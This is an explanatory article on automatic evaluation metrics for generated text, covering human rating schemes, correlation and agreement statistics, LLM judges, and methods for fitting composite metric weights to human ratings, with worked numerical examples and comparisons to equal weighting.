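# Automatic evaluation metrics weighted to fit human ratings, and panels of LLM judges: how they work and how far they can be validated

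## Metrics, human ratings and the statistics that compare them

An automatic metric is a program that scores machine-written text, such as a translation or a summary, without a human reading it. Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, developers use metrics to decide which of two translation systems to release, or whether a change to a chatbot made its answers less safe. A single metric usually measures only part of what readers care about, so researchers often combine several into a composite metric, typically a weighted sum, and choose the weights that bring the total closest to human ratings. In recent years they have also used large language models as LLM judges, which score or label another model's output as instructed, and have pooled several of these into judge panels that return one verdict. Both practices depend on meta-evaluation, in which researchers collect human and automatic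 scores for the same outputs and measure how well they match.

Much of the evidence comes from machine translation, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings of competing systems each year and invites developers to predict them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 metrics and judges. The next round is at WMT26 in Budapest at the end of October 2026.

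### What a metric takes in and returns

Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" A correct translation would be "We don't speak Italian."

BLEU, a word-overlap metric from 2002, compares a translation with a human-written reference. It finds what share of the translation's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word runs also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. Leaving punctuation aside, the faulty translation matches the correct version on two words of four, one pair of three and no triples. A single zero makes the mean zero unless the program smooths the counts, which is one reason to compute BLEU over an entire test set. Two better attempts, "I don't speak Italian" and "We don't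 speak Spanish", each share three words, two pairs and one triple with the reference, so BLEU gives them the same score, although the first has the wrong pronoun and the second the wrong language. The opposite failure is just as common. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of metrics, points out that a paraphrase with an identical meaning can score low.

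COMET is a learned metric, meaning its developers fitted it to human ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called the Estimator, which uses a pretrained multilingual language model to turn the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors. It computes the element-by-element products and absolute differences between the translation's vector and each of the other two. It then joins these results to the translation and reference vectors and feeds them to a small neural network that returns one number. Training adjusts the model to minimize the squared difference between that number and the human score. A composite metric's weights are fitted to human ratings in much the same way, but it has only a handful, while COMET has millions. Another version of COMET leaves out the reference, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains.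 Newer learned metrics start from larger models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents two that use Google's Gemma 3, one that returns a score and one that marks the passages that contain errors.

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing instructions and the text to assess, and the evaluator extracts a score or label from its reply. Lavie and colleagues sent one templated prompt to twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, without worked examples or fine-tuning. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) uses GPT-4 as its judge, with instructions to find error spans. For safety, the verdict is often yes or no. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's query and a chatbot's response, then asked six yes/no questions about the response, such as whether it was safe, whether it was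 a refusal and whether it included warnings.

### What human raters record

The simplest form of human rating is a Likert scale, a short row of numbered grades with descriptions for some or all of them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used one from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). In 2017, WMT moved to direct assessment, a finer variant in which raters score each translation on a continuous scale up to 100. Such scales are quick to use, but raters have to decide for themselves how much a given error should lower the score.

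In error-based scoring, the rater marks errors and a formula computes the score. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator gives each error a category and a severity. In the scheme of Freitag and colleagues, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A translation with one mistranslated phrase, one slightly clumsy phrase and one wrong quotation mark therefore scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, and lower is better. The team tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell systems apart. Error Span Annotation, a cheaper hybrid, has raters mark the errors without categories and then set a slider from 0 to 100. WMT used it for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025.

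Raters can also give a pairwise preference, a judgement of which of two outputs is better. WMT ranked systems using such preferences between 2008 and 2016. Raters do not have to agree on a scale, but their preferences do not record how much better the chosen output was. Researchers sometimes derive preferences from scores. WMT, for example, counted one translation as better than another of the same sentence only if their direct assessment scores differed by more than 25 points. Rei and colleagues trained another version of COMET on such pairs, and it beat their two versions fitted to scores in seven of eight language pairs with English as the source.

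Safety evaluations mostly use the labels "safe" and "unsafe", sometimes with a middle category such as "dual use" for queries that could serve good or bad ends. Labels have no numerical distance between them, so comparing them requires different statistics from comparing scores.

The choice of raters can matter as much as the rating form. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate outputs from WMT 2020 with the full documents in view. For English to German, one of the "systems" was a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased. WMT's standardised scores, supplied by researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten. The professionals' MQM ratings ranked it third, behind only the two other human translations. For Chinese to English, where WMT had used crowd workers, the old ranking correlated negatively with the new one. Most automatic metrics agreed with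 the professionals better than WMT's own human scores did. A claim that a metric "agrees with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were and what they had to record.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Suppose four translation systems each translate the same three sentences, and human raters and a metric score every translation from 0 to 100. The numbers below are invented.

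| System | Human: sentence 1 | 2 | 3 | Human mean | Metric: sentence 1 | 2 | 3 | Metric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | **80** | 60 | 90 | 75 | **75** |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | **70** | 80 | 60 | 70 | **70** |
| C | 70 | 50 | 60 | **60** | 50 | 70 | 45 | **55** |
| D | 50 | 60 | 40 | **50** | 70 | 50 | 60 | **60** |

A system-level comparison uses the two columns of means. Humans rank the systems A, B, C, D, and the metric ranks them A, B, D, C.

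*Pearson's r* measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. It is the sum of the products of each pair's deviations from the two means, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. Both columns average 65, so the human deviations are 15, 5, −5 and −15, the metric's are 10, 5, −10 and −5, and r = 300 / √(500 × 250) = 0.85. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that one system far from the rest can dominate r, because r uses distances.

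*Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r computed on ranks, here 1, 2, 3, 4 against 1, 2, 4, 3. It comes to 0.80.

*Kendall's τ* looks at pairs. Four systems make six pairs, and a pair is concordant if humans and metric put the same system ahead, discordant if they do not. Only C and D are discordant, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. (Ties need a convention of their own.)

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order, here 5/6 or 83%. With no ties, it equals (τ + 1) / 2. A metric that ordered pairs at random would average an accuracy of 50% and a τ of 0.

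The same swapped pair has now produced 0.85, 0.80, 0.67 and 83% under different statistics, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same one. In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues argued for pairwise accuracy because developers mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, and because some metrics' scores cover different ranges in different languages and so cannot be pooled in one Pearson or Spearman correlation. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET gave the higher score to the system humans preferred 83.4% of the time, and BLEU did so 74.6% of the time. But many of those pairs were close to equal in quality, and in those cases the human preference may have been due to chance. On the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant difference in human ratings, the figures rose to 96.5% and 88.2%. WMT has since adopted a "soft" pairwise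 accuracy, which rewards a metric when the statistical confidence in each difference between its scores is close to that for the human ratings.

Segment-level evaluation compares the human and metric rankings separately for each sentence. For sentence 1, humans rank the systems A, C, B, D and the metric ranks them B, D, A, C. Two pairs are concordant and four discordant, so τ = −0.33. Sentence 2 has three of each, giving τ = 0, and sentence 3 has five concordant and one discordant, giving τ = 0.67. The average τ is 0.11, with 10 of 18 pairs (56%) in the right order. The same metric ordered 83% of the system pairs correctly, but it does little better than chance on single sentences. Its system-level results are better because averaging cancels much of the error. For example, it scores system A 30 points too low on sentence 1 and 20 too high on sentence 2. Conversely, a small, steady bias towards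 one system can reverse the order of two close systems while leaving most sentence rankings intact.

Real data show the same split. For English to German, Freitag and colleagues found that metrics' Kendall correlation with MQM averaged 0.637 at the system level and 0.228 at the segment level. In the 2025 WMT results for language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 shared first rank at the system level but came eighteenth at the segment level. YiSi-1, an older metric that measures how close a translation is in meaning to the reference, came fourth at the system level and first at the segment level.

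Scores can be grouped sentence by sentence, as above, or at the system level. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, also describe pooling all outputs into one list and computing a correlation within each system across inputs. Combining these four groupings with three correlation coefficients gives twelve measures. On a standard set of rated summaries, no two of the twelve ranked the same 32 metrics identically, and changing the grouping made a larger difference than changing the coefficient.

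### Agreement on labels

The obvious statistic for labels is the share of items on which two raters agree, but it misleads when one label is rare. If humans flag 3 of 100 chatbot responses as unsafe and a judge flags 3 different ones, they agree on the other 94. Raw agreement is then 94%, even though the judge missed every response the humans flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual rate. Both raters flag 3% of responses, so p_e = 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418, and κ = (0.94 − 0.9418) / 0.0582 = −0.03, slightly worse than chance. The table compares this judge with three others on the same 100 responses.

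| What the judge flags | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 responses, none of the humans' 3 | 94% | −0.03 |
| 3 responses, 1 of the humans' 3 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 3 responses, 2 of the humans' 3 | 98% | 0.66 |
| Nothing | 97% | 0.00 |

A judge that passes every response has higher raw agreement than two of the other judges. Kappa reveals this problem, but it also rises by a third of the range from zero to one when the judge catches just one more harmful response, so an estimate based on so few flagged cases is fragile. Kappa also combines missed harm and false alarms, so measuring them separately requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

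Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled together. It can be used with more than two raters and with missing labels. In the example, D_o is 0.06 and D_e is 0.0585, so alpha is again about −0.03.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues met the rare-label problem when they translated query-response pairs from English into five languages and checked whether each judge repeated its verdict. On requests for advice in areas such as finance, the model Command-A gave matching answers to "does the response refuse?" 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00 because almost no response was a refusal. On "is the response safe?", Command-A's answers matched more often than Claude Haiku 4.5's (98.67% against 80.04%), but its alpha was lower (0.09 against 0.58). The team reports both figures because a low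 alpha can come from a lopsided set of labels as well as from an inconsistent judge.

### Reliability and validity

The translation test measures reliability, which is whether a judge gives the same answer when asked the same question again in identical or equivalent words. Agreement between two raters is also evidence of reliability. Validity is whether the score measures what its users claim it measures. In the advice set, GPT-4o-Mini gave every response the same safety label in every language, so its labels were perfectly consistent, but alpha is undefined because the expected disagreement is zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the English responses unsafe, and the other judges did not. The study had no human labels to show which judges were right, so its results are evidence only about reliability.

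Human ratings also have limited reliability. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes both as better than simpler rating methods achieve. Freitag and colleagues estimate that reproducing the full MQM ranking of systems with an expected τ of 0.9 takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. A low correlation between a metric and human ratings may therefore be due as much to unreliable ratings as to the metric.

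A metric can correlate respectably with human ratings without being valid. The WMT organisers include "sentinel" metrics that lack information a sound evaluation needs. One of them, SENTINEL-CAND, scores a translation from its text alone, with neither the source nor a reference, so it cannot check whether the translation is faithful. At the system level it did poorly in 2025, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.572 against 0.849 for GPT-4.1. But at the segment level, on the language pairs with references, it scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 0.489 and well above the other eleven LLM judges.

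## How weights are learned from human ratings

Researchers have fitted weights to human ratings since at least 1997, when Walker, Litman and colleagues published *PARADISE*. The paper compares two spoken train-timetable services, using invented data. Service A asked callers to confirm each detail and needed 23 utterances to find a train. Service B confirmed details in passing and needed 10. But A got the details right more often, with a kappa of 0.777 between the details exchanged and those in the caller's instructions, against 0.555 for B. These figures don't show whether accuracy or brevity matters more to callers. To find out, PARADISE has users rate their satisfaction, then uses linear regression to find the weights on task success and on measures such as length that predict those ratings with the smallest squared error. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*,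 PARADISE's developers applied the method to a system named TOOT and found that the strongest predictors of satisfaction were speech-recognition quality, task success and elapsed time.

Weights learned from human ratings reflect how those particular raters judge. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a PARADISE model trained on dialogues with novice users could not predict the ratings of experienced users.

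In machine translation, some early work tuned individual metrics. METEOR, a metric from 2005, matches the words of a translation to those of a reference, and also accepts word stems and synonyms. It balances the share of the translation's words that match the reference against the share of the reference's words that the translation covers, and lowers the score for scrambled word order. Its developers first set the balance and the word-order penalty by hand, and later tuned them to raise the correlation with human judgements. The methods below apply the same idea to whole sets of metrics.

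### Preparing the scores and holding data back

The first step is to run every candidate metric on outputs that people have already rated. This gives a table with one row per output, one column per metric and one column of human ratings. The number of rows varies widely. *METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024), which combined existing metrics for five tasks, used 150,343 rated translations for tuning but only 510 rated summaries from SummEval, a standard set of news summaries.

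MetaMetrics then puts the metrics on a common scale. It clips each score to the metric's valid range, computes (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), and subtracts the result from 1 if a high score means poor quality. For example, MetricX-23 runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). A raw score of 5 becomes 0.2 and then 0.8, while a score of 26 is clipped to 25, which becomes 1 and then 0.

*METAMETRICS-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024), a version for translation, learned these weights for metrics that use a reference: 1.0000 for the largest MetricX-23 model, 0.2055 for COMET and 0.2733 for XCOMET-XL, a larger relative of COMET. A translation with rescaled scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 therefore gets a total of 0.80 + 0.175 + 0.246 = 1.221. Totals can exceed 1 without causing problems, and only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every total by the same positive number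 leaves correlations unchanged.

A metric's influence on the total depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. If most MetricX scores in a dataset lie between 0 and 5, they take up only a fifth of the rescaled range, so the metric affects the total less than a weight of 1 suggests. Converting each score to a z-score (its distance from the metric's mean in standard deviations) avoids this problem because every metric then has the same spread.

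The next choice is the objective, the quantity that the fitting maximizes or minimizes. It can be the squared error against the ratings, the probability of the preferences people expressed, or a rank correlation. The objective largely determines which algorithm can fit the weights.

The last step is to test the weights on data not used for fitting, since weights almost always perform better on the data they were fitted to. Joty, Guzmán and colleagues (2017), in *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation*, divided the WMT 2012 data into ten parts, fitted on nine and tested on the tenth. They kept each document whole, so that no test sentence came from a document used for fitting. They also fitted weights on all of the 2012 data and tested them on 2011. Winata and colleagues tuned on 30% of the summaries and tested on the other 70%. For translation they tuned on 2020 to 2022 and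 tested on 2023 and 2024, which is a harder test because both the systems and the texts had changed.

### Logistic regression on pairs

Joty and colleagues wanted to know whether discourse structure, the way main and subordinate clauses fit together, could improve existing translation metrics. They built metrics that compare a translation's clause tree with the reference's, and then had to decide how much weight to give the new metrics.

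For the human data, judges ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, and each ranking yields ten pairs. The team dropped ties and repeated judgements from the training data, which cut the 2013 Czech-to-English set from 85,469 judgements to 46,397 pairs. They kept both in the test data.

The model predicts which translation of a pair people preferred. Let u₁ and u₂ be the lists of metric scores for the two translations and w the list of weights. The predicted probability that people preferred the first is

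P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(u₁ − u₂))),

where w·(u₁ − u₂) is the difference between the two weighted sums. If the sums are equal, P is 0.5. The fit looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. The formula has no constant term, and the team found that adding one did harm. A constant would favour whichever translation happened to come first.

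Suppose the first translation scores 0.6 and 0.5 on two metrics, the second scores 0.5 and 0.7, and people preferred the first. With weights of 4 and 1, the difference between the weighted sums is 4 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so P = 0.55. Raising the first weight to 8 increases the difference to 0.6 and P to 0.65. This pair therefore favours a higher first weight, while pairs on which the first metric scored the less preferred translation higher favour a lower one. The fitted weights balance these effects and the penalty. Because P changes smoothly with the weights, a standard optimiser can find them by following the slope.

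The weights can be negative, so the fit can make use of a metric that correlates negatively with human ratings. TERRORCAT, one of the existing metrics, had a segment-level Kendall's τ of −0.186 on the 2012 data. Combining it with the better of the two basic discourse metrics gave −0.104 with equal weights and 0.196 with learned weights, very probably because the regression gave TERRORCAT a negative weight.

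The team's largest composite, DiscoTK-party, combined 18 existing metrics with five discourse metrics, using weights learned from three years of WMT data. It came first at WMT 2014 at both the segment and the system level. The three largest weights went to TERp-A, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference; a version of METEOR that recognises paraphrases; and a version of ROUGE, a family of word-overlap metrics. A discourse metric had the fourth largest weight.

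### Bayesian optimisation of a rank correlation

Researchers who report Kendall's τ may prefer to maximise τ itself. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this, because it moves each weight a little in the direction that improves the objective, and a small change in a weight usually does not change τ at all.

| Translation | Human rank | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
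| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Give metric 1 a weight of 1 and metric 2 a weight of w. While w is below 1/3, the composite ranks C above B, so one pair of three is wrong and τ is 0.33. Between 1/3 and 2, all three pairs are right and τ is 1. Above 2, B overtakes A and τ falls back to 0.33. A program that starts at w = 0.1 and tries 0.11 sees no change, so it has no slope to follow. At 1/3 and 2, τ jumps and has no slope either. With thousands of outputs the steps are smaller and more numerous, but each one is still flat. (The logistic curve in the previous method can be seen as a smooth replacement for these steps.)

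MetaMetrics uses Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the value of τ at the weights it tries. The program computes τ for five initial sets of weights and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model gives a predicted τ and an uncertainty for every untried set of weights, on the assumption that similar weights give similar values of τ. The program then picks the next set by a rule that favours high predictions or large uncertainty, computes the true τ for that set, and updates the model. After 100 such steps (40 for question answering), it returns the best weights it has found. Each trial takes fairly little computation, because the metrics have already scored every output and the program only has to add up the scores with new weights.

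These weights are not guaranteed to be the best possible. Anugraha and colleagues searched for weights for nine reference-based metrics, and trying every combination of only 0 and 1 would take 512 trials. Winata and colleagues also tried weighting the products of pairs of metrics, so that one metric's score could change the effect of another's. But nine metrics make 36 such products, and the plain weighted sum did better on average.

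The MetaMetrics-MT search limits each weight to between 0 and 1. The lower limit rules out negative weights, but the upper limit has little effect because only the ratios between weights matter. Six of the nine metrics ended up with a weight of zero, including the two smaller versions of MetricX-23, even though both correlated well with human ratings. An informative metric may get a weight of zero only because it repeats what another metric already contributes.

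The set of metrics that the search keeps is also not unique, as suggested by the toy example, where every w between 1/3 and 2 fits the human ranking equally well. For translation without references, the MetaMetrics-MT search kept three metrics, while the search in *METAMETRICS* kept four, using human ratings from the same three years and much the same candidate metrics.

Anugraha and colleagues also fitted separate weights for each language pair in their training data. These did no better overall than weights fitted to all the pairs together. Joty and colleagues had found that separate weights did slightly worse.

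### Boosted trees

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a summary that scores 0.2 for accuracy and 1.0 for fluency gets the same total as one that scores 0.6 for both, although many readers would reject the first. Decision trees can represent a rule such as "if accuracy is below 0.3, give a low score regardless of fluency".

The second method in MetaMetrics, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence. The first tree roughly predicts the human rating from the metric scores, each later tree predicts the remaining error, and the final score is the sum of their outputs. XGBoost doesn't give each metric a single weight. Researchers can compute an importance for each metric from how much the trees use it, but Winata and colleagues regard this as harder to interpret than the weights from Bayesian optimisation.

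Because every additional metric takes time to run, they prune the set:

1. Train the trees on all the metrics, with cross-validation, and record how well the predictions agree with the human ratings.
2. Find the metric with the least importance and remove it.
3. Train again on the rest, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Return the version with the best cross-validated agreement.

The trees minimise squared error for summaries and absolute error for translation. Where Kendall's τ is the measure of agreement, it is used only to choose among the pruned versions.

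This flexibility needs data. *AutoMetrics*, a later comparison, trained XGBoost on MetaMetrics' set of metrics for two tasks with only 57 and 37 training examples, and the model's predictions correlated negatively with human ratings (τ of −0.214 and −0.119).

### Regression on generated judges

The methods described so far all assume that suitable metrics exist. But someone building a travel planner may have only a few dozen user ratings and no metric for what makes a travel plan good. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. It uses a description of the task and a small set of human ratings to produce candidate metrics and then weight them.

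In the *Generate* step, a language model proposes criteria for the task and turns them into LLM judges. By default it makes 17 judges: ten that each apply a single criterion, five that follow a detailed rubric, one that is given rated examples, and one whose prompt an optimiser has rewritten.

The retrieval step adds the generated judges to a bank of 48 published metrics. Each has a "metric card" that describes its purpose and limits. A search model shortlists candidates by comparing the cards with the task description, and a language model picks the final 30.

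*Regress.* The program converts all scores to z-scores and fits the weights by partial least squares. Ordinary regression is unreliable when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings, or when metrics overlap, because it can give one metric a huge positive weight and a nearly identical metric a huge negative one. Partial least squares instead finds the weights w, with squares that sum to 1, that maximize the squared covariance between the composite Xw and the human ratings y, where X is the table of metric scores.

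The solution to that problem is simple. Each weight is proportional to the metric's own covariance with the ratings, or to its own correlation with them if the scores are z-scores. Three metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. If the first two are nearly identical, each still gets its full weight, whereas the MetaMetrics search would tend to drop one. This keeps the fit stable but counts the duplicated information twice.

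The program then keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fits again. Finally, it removes any generated judge with a negative weight, because a high score from a judge written to reward quality should not lower the predicted rating. Published metrics may keep a negative weight, since length, for instance, can reasonably count against conciseness.

The user receives a report listing the chosen metrics with their weights and correlations. For product descriptions, the five weights ranged from 14.9% to 26.3% of the total, not far from the 20% that equal weighting would give each metric.

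Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five sets of human feedback. The last three columns of the table give Kendall's τ with that feedback. The plain LLM judge and AutoMetrics both used Qwen3-32B.

| Task | Items | Human signal | Best existing metric | LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences (SimpEval) | 360 | Score, 1–100 | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 20,324 | Helpfulness, 1–5 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
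| Product descriptions (EvalGen) | 100 | Thumbs up or down | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completions (RealHumanEval) | 5,204 | Accepted or rejected | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans (CoGym) | 72 | Score, 1–5 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics scores highest in every row, but it beats every alternative by a large margin only on product descriptions. The paper reports that gain as 33.4%, although its own figures (0.382 against 0.272) give 40%. On travel plans, another method that asks a language model to invent three criteria and their weights reached 0.353. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen, AutoMetrics fell to −0.034 on travel plans, while the plain judge scored 0.199.

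The paper's confidence intervals cover variation over five runs, but not the uncertainty from testing on one particular sample of outputs. This is why the best existing metric has an interval of zero in every row. The omitted uncertainty is considerable for the two smallest tasks, which had at most 43 product descriptions and 35 travel plans left for testing after 57 and 37 were used for training.

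Ryan and colleagues varied the training set from 5 to 640 examples on the three larger tasks and found that performance levelled off at about 80. With fewer examples, results varied widely from run to run. When many metrics are compared on few ratings, the one that scores best may fit them only by chance. With 37 ratings and 30 candidate metrics that have no real relation to the ratings or to one another, the strongest correlation would still average nearly 0.4. The team saw signs of this on travel plans, where generated judges alone reached 0.433 on development data and adding the published metrics lowered the result to 0.329. By default, the program therefore leaves out the bank of published metrics when it has fewer than 80 ratings.

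On the same development data, the top metric alone beat the regression-weighted composite of five metrics on travel plans (0.356 against 0.329) and narrowly on chatbot answers (0.393 against 0.387). It did worse on the other three tasks, most clearly on product descriptions (0.353 against 0.474).

Agreement with ratings was one of three kinds of validity the team considered. Another was whether the metrics cover the right content. The team gives no number for this, only the reports and the judges' written reasoning for users to inspect. The third was whether the scores respond to quality and to little else. To test this, the team had a language model make deliberately worse versions of outputs from three of the datasets. AutoMetrics scored the worse version lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, against 50% by chance. Its scores were also steadier than a random baseline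 when the team rephrased or reordered outputs without changing their quality. These are useful checks, but deliberate damage is probably easier to detect than the difference between two ordinary answers.

The team also used AutoMetrics to improve an agent on tau-bench, a simulated airline help desk. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and fitted AutoMetrics to the benchmark's automatic pass-or-fail results, which stood in for human ratings. AutoMetrics selected five metrics, then removed two because their weights were negative. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's prompts to raise the composite score. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Using the pass-or-fail results directly gave a similar improvement, to 68%. The experiment shows that a learned composite can guide optimisation, but it doesn't show that a composite learned from human ratings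 would work equally well.

Weights learned this way depend on the model that does the judging. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model performed worse when another ran them, so changing the judge model requires fitting the weights again.

### How the choice of rating changes the weights

Each method here fits one kind of human rating at a time, chosen before the fitting starts. SummEval has ratings for coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance. BenchmarkLLM, a second set of rated summaries, has a coherence score and a yes/no label for faithfulness to the article. Winata and colleagues ran a separate search for each kind of rating. The table lists the metrics that received a weight above zero in some of these searches, with the strongest LLM-based metrics left out.

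| Dataset and rating | Metrics with a weight above zero |
|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | BLEURT, chrF, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-4, SummaQA |
| SummEval, consistency | BERTScore, BLEURT, chrF, SummaQA (two versions) |
| SummEval, fluency | BERTScore, BLEURT, chrF, SummaQA (two versions) |
| SummEval, relevance | BERTScore, BLEURT, chrF, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-4, ROUGE-WE1, SummaQA |
| BenchmarkLLM, faithfulness | chrF, SummaQA (two versions) |
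| BenchmarkLLM, coherence | BARTScore, BERTScore, BLEURT, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |

The two BenchmarkLLM searches have no metric in common because individual metrics correlate differently with faithfulness and coherence. One version of SummaQA, which tests whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the article, had a τ of 0.330 with faithfulness and −0.003 with coherence. BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the summary with a reference, had a τ of 0.046 with faithfulness and 0.264 with coherence. A composite tuned for coherence would therefore give no weight to the metric that best detects unfaithful summaries.

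The weights depend on the dataset and the candidate metrics as well as the rating. For coherence, only BLEURT and ROUGE-1 were selected on both datasets, so a different collection of summaries and raters can change the selection even when the rating has the same name. When Winata and colleagues added stronger metrics, including G-Eval, an LLM judge that uses GPT-4, the search for fluency gave G-Eval all the weight, while the search for coherence spread it over eight metrics.

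A developer who wants one overall score still has to decide how much weight to give coherence relative to consistency. Averaging the four human ratings before fitting is a decision to weight them equally, and a high correlation with that average is not evidence that equal weights are right.

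## How much learned weights improve on equal weights

The simplest alternative to learning weights is to put every metric on the same scale and add up the scores. This requires no fitting, only knowing whether higher or lower is better for each metric. Learning weights is worthwhile only if the learned combination agrees with human ratings noticeably better than the equal-weight sum does on outputs not used for fitting.

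### What the correlation of a composite depends on

Suppose two metrics, both converted to z-scores, have correlations r₁ and r₂ with human ratings and a correlation r₁₂ with each other. With weights w₁ and w₂, the composite's Pearson correlation with the ratings is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r₁₂).

The numerator is the composite's covariance with the standardised human ratings, and the denominator is the composite's standard deviation. A high r₁₂ increases the denominator and so lowers R, because errors that the two metrics share don't cancel when the metrics are combined. The best weights are proportional to r₁ − r₁₂r₂ and r₂ − r₁₂r₁. Each is a metric's correlation with the ratings minus the part that the other metric already supplies.

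| r₁ | r₂ | r₁₂ | R, equal weights | R, best weights | Best w₁ : w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.503 | 0.515 | 2.6 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.581 | 0.586 | 1.4 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 1 : 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.387 | 0.500 | 1 : 0 |

In the first row, perfectly tuned weights raise the correlation by 0.012. Keeping equal weights but replacing the second metric with an equally accurate one that makes different errors (the second row) raises it by 0.078, more than six times as much. A simple compromise is to weight each metric by its own correlation with the ratings. In the first row, this raises the correlation to 0.509, which is about half of the possible gain.

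Equal weights do worse in the last two rows. At r₁₂ = 0.8, the weaker metric adds no useful information to the stronger one, and giving it equal weight lowers the correlation below the 0.5 that the stronger metric reaches alone. In the last row, the second metric is nearly useless, and equal weighting lowers the correlation by 0.113. The formula therefore predicts that learned weights help a lot when the metrics differ greatly in quality, but only a little when they are about equally good.

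### MetaMetrics against simple averages

Winata and colleagues compared their learned composites with two simple baselines, an equal-weight average and a correlation-weighted average. The table gives the average of system-level and segment-level results for translation, Kendall's τ for summaries and question answering, and accuracy for RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the higher score to the better of two chatbot answers.

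| Test | Equal weights | Correlation-weighted | Bayesian optimisation | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, with references | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| WMT23, without references | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| SummEval, no LLM-based metrics | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| BenchmarkLLM, faithfulness | 0.226 | 0.256 | 0.356 | 0.406 |
| BenchmarkLLM, coherence | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.308 | 0.411 |
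| Question answering, combined | 0.449 | 0.484 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% |

In the paper's table for translation with references, the correlation-weighted average has the highest overall score. MetaMetrics scores below equal weights when fitted with Bayesian optimisation, and ties with XCOMET-Ensemble, an existing metric, when fitted with XGBoost. These results contradict the paper's claim that MetaMetrics "outperforms all baseline models, including ensemble methods". The XGBoost version beats the correlation-weighted average on five of the nine separate results for the three language pairs and loses on the other four.

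Bayesian optimisation targeted segment-level Kendall's τ, not this overall average. On the closest measure in the table, segment-level pairwise accuracy, it scored about the same as equal weights: 0.610, 0.590 and 0.539 on the three language pairs, against 0.610, 0.588 and 0.543. Its practical advantage is that it kept only three metrics, so it takes less computation to run.

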